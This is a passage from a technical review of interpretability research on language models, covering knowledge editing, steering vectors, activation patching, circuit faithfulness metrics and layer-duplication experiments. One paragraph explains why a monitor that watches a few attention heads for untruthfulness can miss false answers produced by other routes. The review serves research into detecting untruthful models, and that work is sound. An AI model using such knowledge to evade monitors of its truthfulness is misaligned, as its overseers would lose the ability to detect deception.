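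The single-head edits are not entirely local, because each writes through one head but can draw on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The study also covers only one behaviour in one model, and the heads chosen by the probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Training probably created a new route to truthful answers instead of using the existing one. A defender of the original location could cite this, but it supports Wang and Veitch's argument, because if training can create the behaviour at a random head, a successful edit doesn't show where the behaviour was before.

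### When the layer curves agree

Traces may still help in choosing one layer to edit for all facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested this in LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. The researchers moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared editing success at each depth with the average tracing effect there. The rank correlation was .98 in LLaDA but only .33 in Dream.

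The .98 correlation is consistent with the GPT-J results. Hase and colleagues compared different facts at the same layer, while the .98 comes from comparing layers after averaging over facts. Both results can hold if early-to-middle layers are the best place to edit nearly every fact, regardless of that fact's own tracing results.

In Dream, edits still worked deep into the layers where the tracing effect had faded. Faulty tracing is unlikely to be the cause, because two other localisation methods gave almost the same curve. The override explanation fits better. The best token to edit can also differ from the one where tracing finds the strongest effect. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, tracing peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

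A good location doesn't guarantee a successful edit either. At LLaDA's best layers, 92% of edits succeeded when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% did when it was four. For Llama 3 8B, which generates text from left to right, success fell only from 98% to 89%. The researchers had trained each LLaDA edit with the whole answer masked, although the model generates an answer by filling it in over several steps. When they also trained the edit on partly filled answers, success on four-token answers rose to 73% at the same layers. Extra training steps alone raised it only to 39%.

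### Function vectors

The same question about layers applies to steering. A function vector is a steering vector for a task, such as naming a country's capital. It is the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without worked examples. Adding it to the stream while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors often worked best at layers well before the answer became readable with the logit lens. For the past tense of verbs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best layer for steering was about 14 on average, while the answer first became readable at layer 24. The vector may carry the instruction to form a past tense, which later layers then apply to the verb. If so, the layer where an answer appears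 is a poor guide to where to steer.

Nadaf makes a stronger claim about 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model (another count in the paper gives 14). In these, steering worked even though the lens didn't find the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. A more flexible probe found the answer in five of the ten, so in those five the model did hold the information, in a form the lens can't decode.

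The other five are weak evidence that steering works through information no reading method can find, because the two tests score answers differently. Steering counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in a short continuation, usually of up to five tokens. The lens test requires the answer's first token to rank among the top ten for the next position. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, but the lens stayed below 8% even on the steered runs. Because the lens gives the model's own next-token scores at the last layer, the model probably gave many of its right answers a few tokens later, or began them with a different token from the one the lens test counted.

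Other studies find that reading and steering work best at the same depth. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, steered eight models' judgements of how much jealousy a situation would cause. Their vectors represented facts about the situation, such as whether a rival had done better. In most models, the middle-to-late layers were best both for reading these facts and for steering with the vectors. But Shou and Guan used the same vectors for both tests, so a layer that gave a poor vector would tend to do badly on both. Wang and Veitch found the same problem in the study of truthfulness.

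### Locating what fine-tuning changed

Patching usually compares two prompts in one model. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, instead ran the same prompt through Pythia-410M before and after fine-tuning. Copying activations from the fine-tuned version into the original shows which components carry the improvement. Asiaee measured improvement by the probability of the reference answer followed by an end-of-sequence token.

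| Fine-tuning data | Improvement recovered by the top 5 of 408 components | Share of the improvement due to the end-of-sequence token |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 93% | 89% |
| PubMedQA, biomedical questions | 103% | 60–63% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 34% | 6% |

In the first two rows, which appear to show strong localisation, the model mostly learned to stop after its answer. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance, and it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the PubMedQA questions. For GSM8K, most of the improvement was in the worked solutions, and 16 components recovered only 69% of that improvement. The five components are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning stores new knowledge in a few places.

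Asiaee then tested whether the located layers were the best ones to train, using adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to some layers while the original weights stay fixed. With equal numbers of trainable weights, adapters in the located layers had a slightly higher loss on GSM8K than adapters in random layers (1.31 against 1.28). Adapters in the located layers did slightly better on MMLU and PubMedQA, but by less than the variation between training runs.

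A bound in the paper shows why good patching results don't guarantee good training results:

extra loss ≤ L × (patching gap + training gap)

The extra loss is how much worse the adapter does than full fine-tuning, and L is a constant that depends on the loss function. The patching gap is the difference between the patched model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's. The training gap is the difference between the adapter's outputs and the patched model's. Finding the right components reduces only the patching gap.

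However, the experiment didn't fairly test the located components. Asiaee chose the layers by the scores of their attention heads, although MLPs were at least three of the five top-ranked components in every run. Adapters placed using the full ranking might do better.

### Which uses need the true mechanism

A developer who wants to correct a fact, steer a model's tone or place an adapter needs a site where the change works without doing much damage elsewhere. The most reliable way to find one is to try the change at several depths. The researchers who edited LLaDA and Dream chose their layers this way, and those in the ask-or-act study chose steering layers by testing which ones changed the model's decisions. Localisation can narrow the search, as tracing did by pointing to the last subject token. But a developer can use the best site without knowing whether the model normally computes anything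 relevant there. The tests should include reworded prompts and related facts, because an edit can succeed on the original prompt and fail on those.

Monitoring requires more. Wang and Veitch point out that watching a few heads for signs of untruthfulness works only if those heads are the only location, or at least a necessary one. If the model can produce a false answer without them, the monitor may miss it. A monitor can use a signal that merely accompanies the behaviour, but then its developer needs evidence that the signal will still accompany it in unfamiliar situations.

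Removing dangerous knowledge is also harder than changing an answer. In the fact erasure task, an edit succeeds if it makes the right answer less likely after a given prompt. The model may still be able to recall the fact, since Hochman and colleagues found that most facts can be recalled through more than one set of layers. To show that the fact is gone, a developer has to find and test the other sets.

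A developer needs the fullest account of a behaviour to predict what a model will do on new kinds of input. The indirect object circuit, for example, helped Wang and colleagues predict which added sentences would confuse GPT-2 small. Knowing only a good layer for steering the model towards "Mary" would not have suggested that test.

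## Do single measurements add up to a mechanism that carries over?

The indirect object circuit made the prediction about confusing sentences possible because it describes how its heads work together. A layer claim usually reports one kind of measurement, such as how much of the answer comes back when a researcher patches layer 20. A circuit claim combines many measurements, so it has more evidence but also needs more assumptions. Researchers have to assume that a head's measured effect stays the same when other heads change, and that their fast estimates of such effects are accurate. They also assume that a circuit's score doesn't depend on the details of the test, and that the circuit still applies to other prompts and models.

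### Two heads that interact

Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. Kadu and colleagues ask whether the head would still add 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. Patching one head at a time generally can't answer this, even in a network with only two heads.

Let head A feed head B, and let each head's output be a single number, a or b. Head B always computes b = a + 1. In the clean run, a is 1 and b is 2. Here are two mechanisms that could turn these outputs into a logit difference, y:

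- additive: y = a + b
- interacting: y = a + b + (a − 1) × (b − a − 1)

The extra term is an interaction, meaning that one head's effect depends on the other head's output. It is zero whenever A has its clean value, because a − 1 is then 0, and whenever B computes its output from A as usual, because b − a − 1 is then 0. At least one of these conditions always holds when only one head is patched.

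| Run | a | b | y, additive | y, interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and let B respond | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The first three runs can't distinguish the mechanisms, whatever values the researcher patches in, but the last two can. While A is clean, changing b from 2 to 5 adds 3 under either mechanism. Once a is 3, the same change still adds 3 under the additive mechanism (8 − 5) but 9 under the interacting one (10 − 1).

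To see how many such terms could go unnoticed, Kadu and colleagues considered all formulas for y that use powers and products of the outputs up to the third degree. With two heads, such a formula has 10 coefficients, for 1, a, b, a², ab and so on. If B depends on A through a straight-line rule like the one above, single-head patching provides 7 independent constraints on these coefficients, which leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five heads, it provides 16 constraints on 56 coefficients and leaves 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined.

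These percentages don't estimate how much researchers miss in real models, where the connections between heads are rarely linear. Only terms of degree five or higher can stay hidden if the connection is a normalisation step, and no term of this kind can stay hidden if it is a softmax or a gate.

Kadu and colleagues then examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. Single-layer patching was always at least slightly sensitive to every cubic term, because the real outputs scattered around the fitted line. But the interaction they predicted from the connection between the two layers was usually weak under single-layer patching. In 171 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both layers together. In 180 runs, the advantage of joint patching was greater for this interaction than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.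 Single patches could easily miss an interaction like this, though the result doesn't show that the models contain one.

The comparison between single and joint patching also depends on the range of values each covers. When the single patches covered a wider range than the joint ones, joint patching appeared worse at detecting at least one term in 105 of the 185 runs. When the ranges matched, it appeared worse in only 9.

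### Testing the name movers

To measure an interaction directly, a researcher can add the two runs that single-head patching leaves out:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed, B clean) − Y(A clean, B changed) + Y(both clean)

Y is the logit difference, and T is zero if B's effect is the same before and after A changes. In the example above, T is 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0 for the additive mechanism and 10 − 1 − 6 + 3 = 6 for the interacting one.

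Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the indirect object circuit, with S-inhibition heads as A and name movers as B. Each run covered 256 combinations of changed outputs. In the median run, the interaction's root mean square was only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Single combinations could deviate more, and the largest deviation in a run had a median of 17.4%. The extra runs were necessary because a cubic formula fitted to the single-head data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

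The small interaction supports the circuit, since it suggests that a name mover's measured effect still holds when an S-inhibition head changes. But S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and the experiment blocks that route by fixing the name movers' output. It therefore tests only how the two heads' outputs combine afterwards. A small interaction is roughly what we would expect there, because both heads add to the same residual stream and much of what a name mover writes goes directly to the logits.

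Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because they chose the analysis after seeing the data. They then registered their criteria in advance and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts. The interaction was small enough to meet both criteria in all eight sentence templates. One criterion was fairly loose, since it allowed an interaction of up to 1% of the name mover's full range, or about 6.5% of its typical effect.

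The repeat also compared the circuit's heads with control heads, which were early heads with no known role in the task. Most of the control heads' interactions were too close to rounding error to measure reliably. Only 111 of 268 control runs exceeded that error by the required factor of ten, compared with all 281 runs of the circuit's heads. The comparison is therefore unresolved, and because the registered rule required every criterion to pass, the whole result remains exploratory.

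### When attribution patching misleads

In a large network, researchers often can't afford to patch every component separately, let alone in pairs, so many rely on attribution patching. Its estimates are accurate only if the output changes in a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for a curve by adding a second term:

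effect ≈ δ × first derivative + ½ × δ² × second derivative

where δ is the change in the activation. Take the earlier example of a connection whose value falls from 1.0 to 0.2. With a first derivative of 3, attribution patching estimates an effect of −2.4. If the second derivative is 5, the correction adds ½ × 0.64 × 5 = 1.6, and the new estimate is −0.8. Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction relative to the first estimate, here 1.6/2.4 or 0.67, as a warning score.

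The second derivative must account for everything the network does after the patched component. Zhang and Wang also tried using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, but this had almost no correlation with the full curvature (0.04), and correcting with it produced errors above 750%.

The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the change in activation into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

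| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked very well for indirect objects, but it left over 90% of the error for factual recall in the two largest models. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version overshot and more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for a single step.

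Errors like these can leave a real part out of a circuit. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 is one of the previous token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, although Zhang and Wang label it a duplicate token head. Its effect ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction raised it to 12th, within that cutoff.

The warning score flagged this head, but it also raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

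A few exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this gave an average error 17 to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to be similar from prompt to prompt. By learning each component's usual error on a few factual prompts, they cut the error in its estimated average effect by 75 to 79%.

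### The score depends on the ablation

Once researchers have a circuit, they usually test its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported that theirs achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with several small changes to the method. The score rose substantially when they replaced the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads. It fell when they took replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average, and it rose with the number of sentences in the average.

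Wang and colleagues described connections between heads at particular words. The version of the test closest to that description gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit therefore probably omits parts of the model that work against the right answer.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if the researcher first calculates a percentage for each prompt, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the indirect object circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few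 reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model barely preferred either name on those prompts. The circuit therefore matches the model on average, but not on many individual prompts.

The choice of ablation also affects which circuit counts as correct. This explains why the search by Conmy and colleagues recovered the known circuits of two tiny transformers only when it replaced activations with zeros. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt of the same length. Replacing the connection's value with one from another such prompt (resampling) changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit.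 When Miller and colleagues instead defined the true circuit as the one resampling requires, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being studied. In the indirect object sentences, replacing activations with zeros also removes the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, while replacing them with averages leaves it in place. The circuits found with the two methods can both be right, but their scores aren't comparable.

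Researchers also choose whether to keep only the connections in the circuit or every connection that leaves one of its components. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two options for a core of connections that appeared in their copying circuits for every group of tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping only the core's own connections gave about 12% accuracy, and keeping all the outgoing connections of its components added 85 percentage points. A list of heads can therefore seem almost complete even though the proposed connections explain very little of the behaviour.

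Later studies have also found that a good faithfulness score isn't enough. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to adapt models to low-resource languages, tested sets of attention heads by setting all the others to zero. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set kept the most accuracy for several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The comparison set's high score may reflect backups, or the removal of heads that had been interfering with the answer.

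*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tested circuits in models with few connections by replacing activations with their averages. It describes this as a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the proposed explanation is right. The circuits would have had much more trouble passing causal scrubbing.

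Some findings hold up when the ablation changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) checked for this by repeating its main experiments with averages instead of zeros. Gong and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement in their search for backup heads. Their score ranked a backup above another head 94 to 97% of the time, compared with 60 to 75% when heads were removed one at a time from the intact model. The choice of replacement value made much less difference than testing heads in combination.

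### Comparing the search methods

Because the test can change the score so much, researchers need a common one to compare search methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with four tasks and a fixed corrupted prompt for every test prompt. They define faithfulness as

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. They calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. One score is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that promote the right answer. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including any parts that oppose the answer.

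The table gives the second score for indirect objects in two models. The last column is from a small model trained to contain a known circuit, and shows how often each method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it.

| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 44% |
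| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 28% |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 73% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 71% |

The version with integrated gradients did best on average across all tasks and models. Exact patching measures the effects that the other methods only estimate, yet it did far worse than they did on Qwen and worse than random scores on the known circuit. On GPT-2 small, it did slightly better than the other methods.

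Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, which may explain part of this. Another possible reason is that exact patching tests each connection alone, while a circuit test corrupts many at once. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of single effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit. But interactions between connections can't be the whole explanation, because attribution patching also scores connections one by one, and a method that learns to remove many together wasn't the best either.

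The benchmark's second part tests what the located parts represent. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed mechanism first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. Mueller and colleagues moved the supposed position information from one prompt to another and checked whether the model chose the letter at the new position. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked 74% of the time, averaged over layers, when they used directions trained for the purpose. It worked 69% of the time with the ordinary entries of the residual stream and only 55% with sparse autoencoder features. So researchers can find good evidence for a particular step in a mechanism, but on this test, sparse autoencoder features were no more useful for finding it than the stream's own entries.

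### The same task with different prompts

A circuit that passes its tests may still apply only to the prompts used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits mostly carried over to other prompts, although their connections varied from search to search. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits from two searches on prompts with equally common tokens shared only about 39% of their combined connections, but a circuit from one search worked just as well on the prompts from the other. Adding connections found with one group of tokens to the core shared by all groups raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that group's prompts and by 73 points on the other groups' prompts.

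Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar results for subject-verb agreement, where the added connections were 94 to 99% as helpful on other groups of words as on their own. But in the copying task, transfer was weaker in one direction. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for rarer tokens were 92% accurate on more common ones, while its circuits for more common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones, far below the full model's accuracy. They attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer tokens contained more connections. Searching only with common tokens would have found a circuit that often fails on rare ones, even if the underlying mechanism is the same.

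Changing a sentence's form may matter more than changing its words. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the opening pair. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which different sentence templates produced systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. "The indirect object circuit" may therefore be a family of related circuits.

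### More training and larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They did this at many points during training, which covered 300 billion tokens of text.

The individual heads changed function during training, though performance on the tasks remained stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", while head 11.0 began to do more of this.

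To test whether the algorithm for indirect objects also remained the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads:

share = effect of removing the expected heads / effect of removing all heads that could affect the step

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they didn't change dramatically when heads switched roles. Larger models used broadly the same steps but also had duplicate token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked.

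This is good evidence that a description of the steps can remain valid after a list of heads is outdated. The layer numbers would have become outdated too, since the sequence task moved partly from layer 5 to layer 11. But with a share of 50%, other routes may also contribute, and the researchers tracked the algorithm for only one task. All the models also came from one family trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more algorithms and so show less consistency.

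### Grouped-query attention

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. Each head in standard attention has its own queries, keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only 4 such sets. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance fell by 80%.

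| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated text | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 heads | 22 heads | 50 heads |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 heads | 28 heads | 93 heads |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 head | 2 heads | 1 head |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 head | 6 heads | 1 head |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head | 6 heads | 1 head |

The factual recall figures are for facts that every model in a family could recall. (For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text of the paper gives eight heads instead of one.) Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits and may make large models easier to study than researchers had assumed.

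The difference between the families is large, but its cause is uncertain. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and that a proper test would need matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen answered questions. The counts may not be comparable either, because removing one shared set of values in Qwen disables six or seven query heads.

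The single heads are also unlikely to be circuits for these tasks. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts was in the first layer, and removing that layer's attention heads cut factual accuracy by over 90%. Lad and colleagues found that removing the first layer of other models ruined predictions of all kinds, so the Qwen heads may provide something that almost every task needs. Venkatesh's comparison with random heads from the middle layers doesn't rule this out.

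Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits were more stable, because the most important heads were the same for the facts each model knew and the facts its whole family knew. But for Qwen, these two sets were mostly the same facts. The facts the whole family knew made up 70 to 86% of what each Qwen model knew, compared with 32% for Pythia-1.4B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap was 92%, both sets also needed the same number of heads.

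Even among the Qwen models, the location didn't carry over. The most important head for indirect objects was in the last of the smallest model's 24 layers (layer 23), and in layer 0 of the other two.

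## Does a block of layers work as one unit? The layer duplication results

The circuits described so far are sets of heads, neurons or features picked out from many layers. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) proposes instead that some circuits are whole blocks of neighbouring layers. Ng made a 72-billion-parameter model run seven of its layers twice, and the altered model took first place on a public leaderboard. Ng ran the experiments on two gaming graphics cards and published them on a personal blog. They show that some blocks can run twice without harm and perhaps with a small benefit. Ng also concluded that such a block is a single unit with definite edges, which is a much stronger claim.

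### Running seven layers twice

Ng's method, RYS (for "Repeat Your Self"), changes the order in which a model runs its layers and leaves the weights alone. Two numbers, i and j, define each version. The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, goes back to layer i, and continues from there to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. In a model with nine layers, the pair (2, 7) gives the order

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

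The second time layer 2 runs, its input already contains the output of layer 6, which never happens in training. Ng had reason to think a model might still work under these conditions, because Goliath-120b did. A Hugging Face user called Alpindale had built that model in 2023 by alternating overlapping ranges of layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, so early layers of one version received the output of later layers of the other.

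Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, which gives 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible blocks, or 3,241 configurations including the original model. To test them all, Ng needed questions with very short answers and chose two kinds:

- 16 arithmetic questions, such as "What is the cube root of 18228885506341?", which the model had to answer at once, without working;
- social scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, in which the model rates how strongly a person would feel certain emotions.

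Because the two tasks have little in common, Ng reasoned that a block that improved both must have changed something general.

The arithmetic questions allow partial credit, roughly

score = (1 − relative error) × (1 − missing or extra digits / length)

If the right answer is 4,302,459, a model that leaves off the last digit scores 86%, while a crude guess of 4,000,000 scores 93%. So part of any improvement could come from writing the right number of digits rather than better arithmetic.

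The best configuration was (45, 52), which repeats layers 45 to 51. Ng applied it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The last column of the table converts Ng's percentages into points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score | Reported change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
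| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
| Average | | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

The percentages must be relative to the original scores, because if they were points, the six changes would average 4.9, not 2.61. The 17.72% gain is therefore under four points, and the average gain is about one point. First place depended mostly on the model Ng started from, which already averaged about 43.6.

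In the Hacker News post *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng reported improvements on all the benchmarks, but the IFEval score did not improve. Ng also noted that the leaderboard's top four models, which score between 50.77 and 52.08, descend from this one. Their scores are weak evidence about the effect of duplication, because other people had fine-tuned these models further and Ng suspects that some leaderboard entries were trained on the test questions.

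### From heatmaps to indivisible circuits

Ng plotted the change in score for every block as a heatmap, with the block's first layer on one axis and its end on the other. On the arithmetic questions, repeating a block usually helped as long as it ended before about layer 60. Repeating only the very first layers lowered the score, as did repeating almost any of the last 20. The emotional-intelligence heatmap was patchier. Scores improved for blocks that started around layer 45 and ended around layer 55, and results were worse on either side.

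The results so far fit the usual division into early, middle and late stages. The argument for circuits began when Ng repeated single middle layers. This almost always made the model worse, and the few improvements were small enough to be noise. Ng argued that if each middle layer made its own small refinement to the stream, repeating any one of them should help a little. Ng therefore compared the layers in a block to the steps of a recipe, which achieve nothing when repeated singly. In this view, repeating the whole block gives the model a second attempt at the problem.

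A heatmap of a newer model, GLM-4.7, seemed to show where one circuit begins and ends. Among blocks that started at layer 35, those with end positions from 43 to 46 clearly improved the arithmetic score. Shorter blocks didn't improve it, and the benefit collapsed for longer ones. Ng's post describes each circuit as "an indivisible processing unit", and Ng thinks the shorter blocks cut a "maths" circuit in two, while the longer ones include the first step of a different circuit. The emotional-intelligence heatmap had no similar region of improvement, which Ng took as evidence that the circuit was specific to maths.

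### The best of 3,241 noisy scores

With so many configurations and so few questions, some blocks would look good by luck. Suppose that repeating a useless block raises or lowers the score on each arithmetic question at random, typically by 20 points out of 100. The average change over 16 questions would then have a standard deviation of 20/√16 = 5 points. The highest of 3,240 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring useless block would appear to raise the average score by about 18 points.

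That calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. Neighbouring blocks share most of their layers, so their scores rise and fall together, and many blocks damage the model too much to have a chance of scoring highest. If the search were equivalent to only 300 independent attempts, the best useless block would appear to gain about 14 points, and with 30 attempts it would still appear to gain about 10. Averaging in a second, equally noisy test would shrink these figures by 30%. The assumed 20 points is a guess, but the calculation shows why the score used to select a block can't also be used to estimate how much the block helps.

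The smooth regions in the heatmaps don't rule out luck either. Independent noise would look like scattered specks, but every block was tested on the same 16 questions, and duplicating blocks that differ by one layer will often lead to similar answers. A whole region can therefore score well because duplicating its blocks happens to help on those questions.

A search can also select a change that improves the test score without improving the model. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) searched for layers of Qwen3-1.7B to repeat, using perplexity as the score. They found a version whose perplexity was 17.1% lower because it was less confident. Directly adjusting the original model's confidence lowered perplexity by 27.4%. The version from the search also scored 59.2% on a maths benchmark, against 68.2% for the original.

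The leaderboard results partly address this objection. Ng didn't use the leaderboard's questions to choose the block, so a useless block would have had no built-in advantage there. But the number of benchmarks that improved is weak evidence. If each of the six were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five would rise about 11% of the time. The gains on MATH and MuSR are more persuasive because they are larger, though the table gives no error bars. Repeating layers 45 to 51 probably helped this model slightly on these tests.

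The leaderboard scores can't confirm that layers 45 to 51 are a unit, because the post gives them only for the winning block. Confirming it would also require scores for blocks a layer shorter, a layer longer or shifted to one side. The only evidence about the block's edges comes from the small tests that Ng used for the search.

### What an edge in a heatmap shows

Even if the edges in the GLM-4.7 heatmap are real, they don't require a circuit. Suppose that going back to an earlier layer always costs 3 points, because that layer receives a stream unlike any it saw in training. Suppose also that each of layers 35 to 45 adds 0.4 points when it runs a second time, whatever the other layers do, and that repeating layer 46 costs 10 points. Blocks starting at layer 35 would then behave like this:

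| Layers repeated | End position | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 36 | −2.6 |
| 35–41 | 42 | −0.2 |
| 35–42 | 43 | +0.2 |
| 35–45 | 46 | +1.4 |
| 35–46 | 47 | −8.6 |

This invented model has the pattern that Ng describes. Repeating a single layer hurts, nothing improves until the end position reaches 43, and the benefit disappears just after 46. If repeating layer 34 were harmful, the patch would have an edge on the other side too. Yet none of the helpful layers depends on any other. The block has to be long only because its small gains must outweigh the harm from jumping back to an earlier layer, and it has to stop at layer 45 only because repeating layer 46 is harmful.

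Ng acknowledges that the jump back to an earlier layer is likely to do some harm, calls it a "horrible disjuncture", and proposes fine-tuning the layers on either side of it.

A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by repeating layers 35 to 45 but skipping one of them, say layer 40, on the second pass. In the invented model, the gain would shrink from 1.4 to 1.0, whereas it should vanish if the block were indivisible. Ng's sweep couldn't include this test because every configuration repeated an unbroken run of layers.

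The arithmetic heatmap for Qwen2-72B also fits poorly with the recipe account. Ng observed that a block's starting layer mattered much less in this heatmap than its ending layer. If the middle layers contained a series of indivisible circuits, most starting layers would cut into one of them, and most blocks should fail.

GLM-4.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which adds another complication. On the second pass, its routers receive a changed stream and may choose different experts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, identify this as a reason repeating blocks fails in such models. An edge in the heatmap could be where the routing changes too much.

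GLM-4.7 may still have a maths circuit in those layers, but a heatmap only shows how the final score changes. Finding the circuit would require tracing which heads and MLPs pass information to which others. A follow-up in image recognition, *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers for Marine Species* (2026), uses "circuit" more loosely, for each of the 66 blocks of two or more consecutive layers in a 12-layer model, so the word no longer implies that anyone has found a mechanism. The paper acknowledges that it remains unclear why duplication improves performance.

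### Sixty-four sentences in eight languages

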